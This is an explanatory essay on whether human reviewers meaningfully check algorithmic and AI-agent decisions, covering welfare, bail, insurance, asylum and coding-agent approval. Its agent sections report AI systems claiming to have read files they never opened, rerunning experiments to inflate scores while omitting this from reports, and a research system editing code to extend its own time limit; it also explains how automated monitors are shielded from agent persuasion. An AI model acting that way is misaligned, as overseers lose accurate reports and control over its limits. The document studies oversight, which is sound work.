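Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and their participants made a few unfamiliar decisions with no consequences for anybody. Ana might review thousands of claims a year. She has the advantage of training and of knowing that a real person will lose money. But by her four-hundredth file she may have a stock reason for every common recommendation. Some of the students had a stock reason after eight suggestions.

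Experimenters also plant many more errors than reviewers usually meet. Half of the suggestions in the classroom experiment were flawed, and Tao and colleagues warn against treating their acceptance rates as estimates of real use. Suppose, for illustration, that the same rates held in an office whose software was wrong in 5% of cases, or 50 out of 1,000 recommendations. Caseworkers who only clicked would accept about 33 of the wrong recommendations and those who wrote reasons would accept about 21, so writing 1,000 reasons would prevent about 12 mistakes.

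That could be worthwhile if each mistake means someone loses an income. But people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, so the gain could be smaller in practice. It could also disappear if caseworkers let a language model write their reasons. The students had little cause to do that, because they only had to write a brief comment in an ungraded class exercise.

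## What records of deployed systems show about human review

Offices that use decision-support systems collect evidence that experiments can't, because their staff review thousands of real files over months or years. But their records usually show only what a reviewer clicked and perhaps how long she took, not what she read or thought.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

Staff at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, use software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what immigration action to consider next. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) quotes the department's description of how it works. A "business rule" picks out records that meet certain conditions, managers can narrow the results, and the software lists them in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts the recommendation if the action is appropriate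 or rejects it if not.

Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year obtaining the training materials through freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations when accepting them is so much less work.

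Suppose a caseworker has to explain her decision only when she rejects the software's recommendation. If each click takes five seconds and each explanation takes two minutes, she can accept 60 recommendations in five minutes, but rejecting 15 of them would add half an hour. An auditor could later read why she thought the software was wrong in those 15 cases, but not why she thought it was right in the other 45.

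It is sensible to ask caseworkers to explain rejections, because the explanations help the office find faults. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which the Home Office's records had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If a caseworker writes "photograph shows someone else", a colleague can correct the record. But the office could keep this benefit and also ask for a line about each acceptance, so that accepting would no longer be quicker than rejecting.

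The Home Office says that it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations. Accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, and staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. The department also checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. These are real safeguards, but the yearly check does not test whether caseworkers are paying attention, and having to enter the action separately may or may not make them reconsider the case.

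The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportations, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit. The Home Office replied that IPIC never recommends whether to grant an application or bail, only which case a caseworker should deal with next. Both accounts could be accurate, since software can put a man's bail conditions at the top of a list without proposing a change to them, though being at the top can still matter a great deal to him.

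In November 2024, when ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, the ICO accepted the department's explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. The ICO relied on the department's explanations and user guides. It did not watch caseworkers use the software or count how often they rejected its recommendations.

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International asked the same regulator to look at the tool under data protection law. The group's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office uses when tagging migrants. Privacy International argues that inconsistent guidance and "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so some decisions may in effect be solely automated.

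The manuals show that the software makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. They do not show whether caseworkers agree too often, and neither the Home Office's account to the regulator nor Privacy International's analysis gives an acceptance rate.

### Judges who kept disagreeing

Requiring people to explain why they disagree with a system's recommendation does not always lead them to follow it. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. By default, defendants with low or moderate scores were to be released without putting up money. A judge could override that default by giving a reason, and a short phrase such as "flight risk" was enough.

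Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had always followed the recommendations, they would have granted about 90% of defendants release without money bail at the first bail decision. They granted it to only 29%. Judges changed their practice noticeably when the law took effect but gradually returned to their old habits, and the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly.

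Judges had less reason than Home Office caseworkers to avoid disagreeing with a recommendation. Writing a two-word reason took almost no effort, and judges risked more by following a recommendation to release someone than by rejecting it. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the case may be in the newspapers, whereas hardly anyone hears about a harmless man who spends three weeks in jail. A caseworker with a long queue and a supervisor who counts completed files is under pressure to agree.

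The recommendations still influenced judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation made judges considerably more lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that such a recommendation protected their reputations if a release went wrong, although people in the blame experiments described earlier did not blame a judge any less for following an algorithm.

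These judges were clearly not rubber-stamping, but they may not have thought carefully when they disagreed. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to depart from the presumption for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. A requirement to give a reason could not prevent this, because a judge can write "flight risk" about anybody. Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for regional trends. The findings are compatible because Albright studied the first bail decision and Stevenson studied who stayed in jail.

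### What an override rate leaves out

From 2014, staff at Polish job centres entered each jobseeker's answers to 24 questions into a computer, which assigned the person to one of three profiles. The profile determined what help was available, and people in the third profile were eligible for very little. Staff could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study by Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, attributed this partly to lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year.

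The override rates alone do not support the conclusion that Polish staff were rubber-stamping or that Kentucky's judges were thinking for themselves. The study's account of working conditions does support the conclusion about the Polish staff.

Suppose two offices use software that recommends whether to grant or refuse a benefit. In each office, the software makes 10,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers override 100, or 1%. In the first office, every override corrects an error. In the second, reviewers choose which recommendations to override at random, so about 2 of the 100 overrides correct an error and the other 98 reverse a correct recommendation.

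| | No review | Every override corrects an error | Overrides fall at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| Correct results spoiled | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Wrong results at the end | 200 | 100 | 296 |

Both offices would report the same override rate, although one has halved its errors and the other would have done better without any reviewers. When a decision has two possible outcomes, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. An office that wanted to look independent could therefore make its decisions much worse by telling staff to override more often. If reviewers in the first office still made their 100 correct overrides but added 900 wrong ones, the override rate would rise to 10% and 1,000 people would get the wrong result.

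In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm. When judges overrode it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, which an average for the whole court would have hidden.

An override rate can also miss human influence. A Polish clerk who thought the computer would treat someone unfairly might have interpreted one of that person's answers generously before entering it. The computer would then have produced the profile she wanted, and the log would have recorded her as agreeing.

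### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

The time spent on each case is sometimes more informative. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of the health insurer Cigna by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. When a claim did not match, the software sent it to a Cigna doctor, who signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

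Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials, an average of 1.2 seconds each. At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, a doctor could read about five words in that time, so she could not have examined the patient's records. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Under laws and regulations in many states, a doctor was expected to review such claims, and patients received letters that appeared to show that one had. One patient, himself a doctor, claimed $350 for a vitamin D test. Cigna rejected the claim in a letter from a medical director, on the grounds that the test was not medically necessary, and he won only when his appeal reached an independent reviewer. The company expected about 5% of patients to appeal denials of another test it was adding to the system.

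Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine tests and that nobody missed care, because the checks took place after treatment. Its doctors might also say they used their judgment to choose the tests on the list, and that a mismatch rarely needs further review. That could be a good argument for automating the denials openly and justifying the list, much as Ben Green proposes for government algorithms, but it does not justify putting a doctor's name on each denial.

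### Nevada's drafted rulings

Newer systems give the reviewer a finished text. Nevada's employment department planned to use one for unemployment appeals. In the original plan, described in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, a Google system would read the hearing transcript and issue a ruling within five minutes, and an employee would check it. Staff took an average of three hours for the same work. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* adds that at least one referee, the official who decides appeals, would review each recommendation.

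A state official claimed in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that work that used to take hours "now takes five minutes" with the AI tool. But the department had still not launched the tool in early 2026, when it estimated in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* that the work would take longer than that.

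| When | Ruling without AI | AI's draft | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Three hours on average | Within five minutes | An employee checks each ruling |
| May 2025 | Hours | Two minutes | Three to five minutes |
| Early 2026 | Ten minutes to several hours | Five minutes | Ten to 30 minutes |

The latest estimate is the most believable. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so the transcript of a one-hour hearing has about 9,000 words and takes nearly 40 minutes to read. A referee could check little more than the draft's legal citations in five minutes. She could read most of the transcript in thirty, but the AI would then save no time in simple cases.

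The person who signs the ruling may not need to read it all. Under the existing process a referee conducts the hearing, and if she also signs the ruling, she has already heard the witnesses and would notice if the draft got the story backwards. She is much better able to check the draft than Ana, who has never spoken to Mr Reed, though her memory would help less if the drafts reached her in a batch three weeks later.

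The delay was partly due to problems with accuracy. When the department tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. Christopher Sewell, who runs the department, said both problems had been fixed. The contract requires the tool to be right in nine cases out of ten, as judged by state workers, and the state hopes for somewhat better. At 90% accuracy, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees caught half of those, 50 people or their former employers would still receive a wrong ruling. Whether this is worse than before depends on how often referees made mistakes on their own, which the contract's target does not measure.

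By early 2026 Nevada had spent $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million budget, and the pandemic backlog that had prompted the project was gone. Referees should so have more time to check the drafts, unless the state uses the savings to employ fewer referees. Skip Daly, a state senator, worries that staff will gradually become comfortable relying on the tool.

The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, a 2026 opinion piece, says that the state has now introduced the tool and that claimants cannot opt out. The most useful evidence would be how often referees change a draft's outcome and how often they turn out to be right. The state's published targets cover the tool's speed and accuracy instead.

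### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has given AI a smaller role in asylum claims. One tool summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, and another finds and summarises official information about the applicant's country. A caseworker still decides the claim and writes the reasons. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said it was not possible for staff to use the interview summary tool to decide a claim.

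The Home Office tested both tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group, which implies that the task took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The policy search saved 37 minutes a case. In quality checks on a sample of decisions, results were similar with and without the tools, and none of the faults identified was linked to the summaries.

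Technical specialists checked every summary in the pilot before a caseworker saw it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faulty summaries, which were the cases where their review mattered most.

Caseworkers would also have found the summaries hard to check, because there were no references showing where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left these out to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said that this limited the time they saved. In the survey, 23% of users, which would be six of the 26 respondents, were not fully confident in the information.

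The evaluators interviewed 11 staff to find out whether they relied on the summaries too much. None thought the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. They were surely sincere, but the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment also gave written reasons that left out what had apparently influenced them. A caseworker will not feel influenced by a summary's omission of a beating in a police station, and requiring her to give reasons will not lead her to discuss the beating if she does not know about it.

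The Home Office recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after any wider launch. By January 2026, every asylum decision-maker could use the policy search, according to *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. In June 2026, Alsherif and Deen's *AI in Asylum Decisions* described both tools as in use and objected that they write new text instead of retrieving what is in the documents. The immigration law service EIN reports a legal opinion that the tools may breach duties of fairness, data protection and equality.

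### Planting errors

Planted errors can distinguish the two offices that both overrode 1% of recommendations. Reviewers in the office that caught half of the real errors should catch about 20 of 40 planted ones. Reviewers who override 1% of recommendations at random would probably catch none, and the chance that they would catch three or more is below 1%.

For years, airports have tested screeners with software that projects images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real passengers' bags, then shows the screeners whether they spotted them. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez used such records from an Australian airport in a 2016 study and found that detection declined in longer sessions when bags were arriving quickly. Undercover teams also carry real objects through checkpoints. In 2015, American news media reported that Department of Homeland Security investigators had got mock explosives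 or banned weapons past airport staff in 67 of 70 attempts, though passengers watching would have seen the staff inspecting every bag.

People may miss threats partly because they rarely see one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A benefits reviewer whose software is wrong in 2% of cases is in a similar position, though she also has to interpret what she finds. Planting errors among her cases could keep her alert, but her test results would then overstate how well she does when nobody is testing her.

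A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made a similar test possible. Call screeners there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, and for a time the software miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is some of the best evidence that people can usefully check software in their ordinary work. The screeners could also see information about the family and hear what the caller said, so they did not depend on the score to understand the case.

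Planting an error in a benefits office is harder than adding a picture of a gun to an X-ray. Somebody has to find or build a believable file with a known right answer, slip it into the queue, and make sure that no real claimant receives the decision. Nevada could easily get test cases from its old appeals in which the tool cited the wrong law or missed documents. The Home Office could use the 9% of summaries that its specialists threw out.

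The detection rate depends on which errors the office plants. Almost anyone will catch a wrong claimant's name at the top of a file, so testing with errors like that may produce a misleading detection rate of 95%. Far fewer will notice that a summary omits a clinic's letter. Staff may also learn to recognise test files or warn each other about them.

Judging individual reviewers takes a lot of test files. If Ana gets one a week and catches 30 of 50 in a year, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. That range is narrow enough to tell her apart from someone who catches nothing, but too wide to rank her against her colleagues.

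### Deciding again without the software

An office can also have a second person decide some cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. This requires no invented files and can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant, but it takes as long as doing the work from scratch. At Nevada's original estimate of three hours per ruling, blind decisions on 200 appeals would take 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year.

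Two careful people can disagree about the same case, so the second decision can't be treated as the correct answer. Suppose blind referees disagree with 12% of the rulings that colleagues signed with AI help. If two blind referees also disagree with each other 12% of the time, the figure is no sign of a problem. If they disagree with each other only 4% of the time, the AI drafts are probably changing outcomes, and a third person would have to review the disputed cases to find out whether the changes are improvements.

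The second reviewer also has to work from the original file. If she reads the same AI summary as the first reviewer, she will miss the same facts, and their frequent agreement will be falsely reassuring.

### Timing reviews and comparing reasons

Measuring review time takes little extra work, because most casework software already records when someone opens and closes a file. Very short times can rule out a real review, as Cigna's figures show. Longer times are ambiguous, since a reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. A short time can also make a careful reviewer look careless if she read the papers before opening the recommendation.

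An office can learn more by checking whether reviewers spend longer on longer files. A reviewer who spends about three minutes on both an 8-page file and an 80-page file probably isn't reading the longer one, even if three minutes is a reasonable average. Spending longer on longer files is harder to fake than meeting a minimum time, but a reviewer who skims every document would do it too.

Software can also compare the reasons in thousands of files in an afternoon and pick out repeated text. If Ana has written "no evidence of ongoing treatment" in 300 refusals, an auditor could check whether it is true of each claimant. Sometimes it will be, and she may have repeated it because the cases were similar or because a lawyer told her to use those words. When AI drafts the reasons, the software is more likely to miss a repeated bad argument, because a model can word it differently each time. The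 auditor would then need to compare the grounds for refusal instead of the wording, so someone would have to read a sample or check how another model has sorted them.

When AI drafts the reasons, the office can compare each draft with the version the reviewer signed. If Nevada's referees changed the outcome, a factual finding or the legal reasoning in some drafts, that would be better evidence of review than a signature. An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, because it may have been right. If managers rewarded edits, reviewers would soon make trivial ones.

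## Human approval of actions by AI agents

A Nevada referee who checks an AI's ruling reviews one finished text. If an AI agent handles Mr Reed's claim instead, Ana has to approve a long series of small actions, and the one that loses him his benefit may not look like a decision.

Suppose the agent takes 15 steps on each claim. At the third step it gets no reply from Mr Reed's usual clinic, so it proposes asking the county hospital for his records. Ana approves, as almost anyone would. The hospital has no records of him for a seven-month period. Every later step is reasonable. The agent notes the gap, applies the rule that a gap can be a sign of improvement, and recommends refusing the claim. Ana could write a respectable reason for approving each step, even though the claim went wrong at the third, which she barely noticed.

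Agents that do research also commit to a direction early. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. When they received negative feedback, they added caveats to their existing findings. A supervisor who first looked at the work in the second week would have found its direction already settled.

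Ana would also have far too many actions to review. If the agent handles 20 claims a day, it proposes 300 actions. At three minutes for each written reason, she would need 15 hours, so the office would need two people to supervise an agent it had bought to save time. If she reviewed all 300 in a working day of seven and a half hours, she would have 90 seconds for each, including the time to read whatever the action was based on.

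Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 15 steps will be right in 86% of claims. Ana would be looking for about three bad actions among the day's 300, and they would affect about three of the 20 claimants.

### How people approve an agent's actions

The best figures come from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The figure also leaves out requests that users have switched off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks disabled.

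Anthropic's controlled study is more informative because it planted an error. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that can approve or block actions in the user's place, and it blocked 937 (89%). The published figures imply this breakdown:

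| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them. Adding this kind of human approval to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 40 requests an hour, Ana would reach her fiftieth after 75 minutes. If she then caught 5% of the agent's three daily errors, she would find fewer than one a week.

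Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human approval looking weak. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command deleted something, so people protecting their own work may well do better. But low personal stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

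The testers only had to approve or reject each command, so the study doesn't show whether writing a reason would have helped. Writing reasons did help the students in the classroom experiment, but they judged only eight suggestions. Nobody seems to have tested it on people who review two hundred requests a day.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one human message and the next), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

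That is plausible, though an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. And programmers can run the code to see whether it works, while Ana can't test a refusal that way.

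### The right answer by the wrong method

An agent's mistakes are hardest to see when its result looks right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average those results, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group.

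By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An office that audited only outcomes would likewise pass an agent that correctly refused one claim by a method that would wrongly refuse the next.

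Ryo also described an error that could go unnoticed because the graph would still look reasonable. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The code still runs, but each label then describes the wrong moment in the fly's walk.

A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so Ryo checked the analysis by plotting both and looking at whether the lines alternated too. This took far less time than reading the agent's log, and it tested something that had to be true if the analysis was sound. A similar aid for Ana might be a chart of Mr Reed's treatment dates next to the dates his clinic was open, but somebody has to know that clinic closures matter before they can design the chart.

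Fieldwork in one laboratory can't show how often agents take such shortcuts. The scientists also had advantages that Ana lacks. They had chosen the tasks, had an answer to compare with the agent's, and reviewed its work afterwards with no claimant waiting for money.

Reading the full record of agents' work is often impractical. Passi and Singh describe an experiment in which a system of five agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. A person reading at normal speed would need half an hour to get through them, all to check the answer to one trivia question.

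### The agent's account of its own work

A supervisor who doesn't have time to read the record will probably base her reasons on the agent's summary, but recent tests suggest that she shouldn't rely on it.

In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared the agents' reports with logs of what they had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four-fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. So in roughly half of all runs, the user wasn't told that the review was incomplete. In these runs, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

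If an agent claims to have read everything and Ana repeats this in Mr Reed's letter, she may be vouching for a file that neither she nor the agent has read.

A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch compared their results with a recent human-devised method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after Epoch adjusted for slower training, and Fable achieved none.

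Both models had repeated almost identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these had little effect or were borrowed from existing work. Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue, so Ana could check every sentence of a report like that and still give bad reasons.

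The agents here were more honest in their transcripts than in their finished reports, so it might help Ana to read the reasoning an agent writes as it works. Passi and Singh warn against relying on that reasoning, citing other research that found models' accounts of their own steps can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. An agent's admission that it fished for a better score is good evidence that it did so, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that it didn't.

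Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company removes the agent's explanations from the input to its automated check, so that the agent can't talk the check into a bad decision. The check receives the user's requests and the action the agent is about to take. It did worse at spotting overeager actions when Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier steps.

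An office could try the same with Ana by showing her each proposed action before the agent's argument for it. This would work well for an action that is dangerous in itself, such as deleting a claimant's records. It would not have helped Mr Reed, because "request records from the county hospital" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that his clinic never replied. Ana needs the facts behind an action, and she should get them from the log rather than from the agent's description.

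Checking only the final product has similar limits in research. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a study of 135 papers written by AI agents. The study found integrity defects in 114 of them and highlighted how much a check of the finished manuscript can miss.

### Where to ask for reasons

A law could require people to give reasons for approving every action an agent takes, its plan, or its most important steps, or for giving the agent its powers. The times below assume 20 claims a day, and that it takes ten minutes to explain the approval of a plan and three minutes to explain anything else.

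| Reasons required for | Ana's daily writing time | What this might catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 15 hours | A form addressed to the wrong person | A harmless-looking step that matters later |
| The plan for each claim | 3 hours 20 minutes | A plan to consult only one source of records | A departure from the plan |
| Each final decision | 1 hour | A refusal that the collected evidence doesn't support | Evidence that the agent never collected |
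| The grant of authority | None | An untested agent, or one with powers it doesn't need | A mistake in one person's claim |

Requiring reasons for every action is the least promising option. Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve each action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from a lighter rule, but its testers' results support the argument. Anthropic proposes instead that humans be able to monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Almost any office could claim to meet that standard, so a law would have to specify what evidence counts.

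People do seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of those rejections must reflect a programmer's taste in design rather than a mistake in the plan. Still, a plan lets a reviewer object while it is easy to change course. But the agent may not follow the plan. The plan for Mr Reed's claim would have said "get records from his clinic", and Ana would have been right to approve it. An office would also need the agent to recognise when it has departed from the plan and to come back to her.

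Limiting the duty to irreversible actions would save the most time. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, Ana would have two or three such actions a day and could explain them all in about seven minutes. But nearly half of the actions in that sample were software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. What counts as irreversible is less clear in a benefits office. An appeal can reverse a refusal, though by then Mr Reed may have lost his flat. The limit would also exempt the request to the county hospital, which was entirely reversible but decided his claim.

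Managers would have to give reasons for granting the agent authority, explaining which steps it may take alone, what tests support this, and when it must stop. This applies Ben Green's proposal about government algorithms to agents. It also covers a case the other options handle badly, where an automated check approves the actions and there is no human approver to ask for reasons. Anthropic made such a check the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and announced in October that it was extending it to most of its other apps.

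It is hard to know how much to specify in advance. The biologists argued about whether to give their agents detailed instructions or sparse ones that left the method to the agent. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the scientists would have done the important thinking themselves. An office that spelled out how to treat every gap in every medical history could justify the agent's authority very well, but would have done much of the agent's work.

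If managers justify an agent's authority by pointing to its limits, they should also make sure the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh recount how the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and set a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

An office could reasonably require reasons for the grant, for departures from the plan and for final decisions. If the agent departed from its plan in two claims a day, Ana would spend a little over an hour a day writing reasons, including why the office was asking the county hospital.

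### When the reviewer understands less than the agent

Asking Ana for reasons at the right point still won't help if she can't follow what the agent did. Even a single recommendation is hard to review when the software outperforms its reviewer, and an agent also carries out a long series of steps that she may not be able to reconstruct.

Theoretical computer scientists already face an extreme version of this. STOC, one of their leading conferences, has changed its rules for 2027 because AI makes it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding their own results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says such authors would most likely be unable to explain their results or answer questions about them. Authors may use AI, but every paper needs a video in which at least one author explains it.

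Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. AI may help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. They could therefore reject a paper with a correct and important theorem because none of its authors can explain it.

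This resembles the live explanations that Adam Samaha recommends as a safeguard against rubber-stamping, and is just as demanding. STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching a 25-minute video for each would take 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. STOC also limits authors to five papers, whereas Ana has 20 claims a day, and recording a 25-minute talk on each would take her more than eight hours.

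The video tests whether an author understands the proof, not whether she produced it. An author could spend a month studying an AI's proof and then explain it well. That is a good outcome for a conference, because the field gains a person who understands the result. For Mr Reed, it also matters when Ana understands the decision. If she doesn't work out why the agent refused his claim until an auditor asks her, she has to be able to reopen the claim.

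Mathematicians can also check that a proof is correct without understanding it. A proof checker, such as Lean, tests every step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed logical rules. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if no human has read the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what people think it means, but the statement may be much shorter than the proof. So STOC can treat understanding and correctness as separate requirements, asking authors for understanding and using a machine to check correctness.

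Ana's office can automate some checks too. Software can verify that Mr Reed is old enough to claim, that he returned his form on time, and that a regulation cited in his letter exists. Some benefits depend on little else, and a reliable checker might make a caseworker's reasons largely unnecessary for those.

Most disputed decisions can't be formally proved correct, because the rules depend on phrases such as "able to work", which no legislature has defined precisely enough for a machine to derive the answer. The facts may also be missing or contested. A checker could confirm that a refusal follows from the premise that Mr Reed has recovered, just as Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions. But he and the office disagree about whether he has recovered, and to settle that, somebody has to find out why the treatment stopped.

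### Visibility and liability

Some legal proposals for AI agents depend less on the person who clicks "approve". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the economics of delegation and on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Employers and clients have long had to deal with human agents who know more than they do, have discretion and may not be loyal. Kolt thinks that AI agents raise the same problems, but that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

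Making Ana give reasons for each approval is a form of monitoring, so his doubts apply to it. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support three principles, two of which are visibility and liability. (The other is inclusivity.)

Visibility means being able to find out what agents are doing. Alan Chan and colleagues, whose work Kolt cites, have studied identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. A good log would let an auditor find the unanswered request to Mr Reed's clinic even if Ana had written nothing about it. Passi and Singh add that before organisations adopt an agent, they should secure access to such records and decide who can stop it or demand that it repeat its work. They would also count a flawed method as an incident to report, which would cover the fruit fly case even though the answer was right.

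Someone has to read the logs, though, and the 7,230 words for a trivia question suggest that there could be a lot to read. An auditor could use the stated reasons to decide where to start. If Ana's letter says that Mr Reed had no treatment for seven months, the auditor can search the log for how the agent established that.

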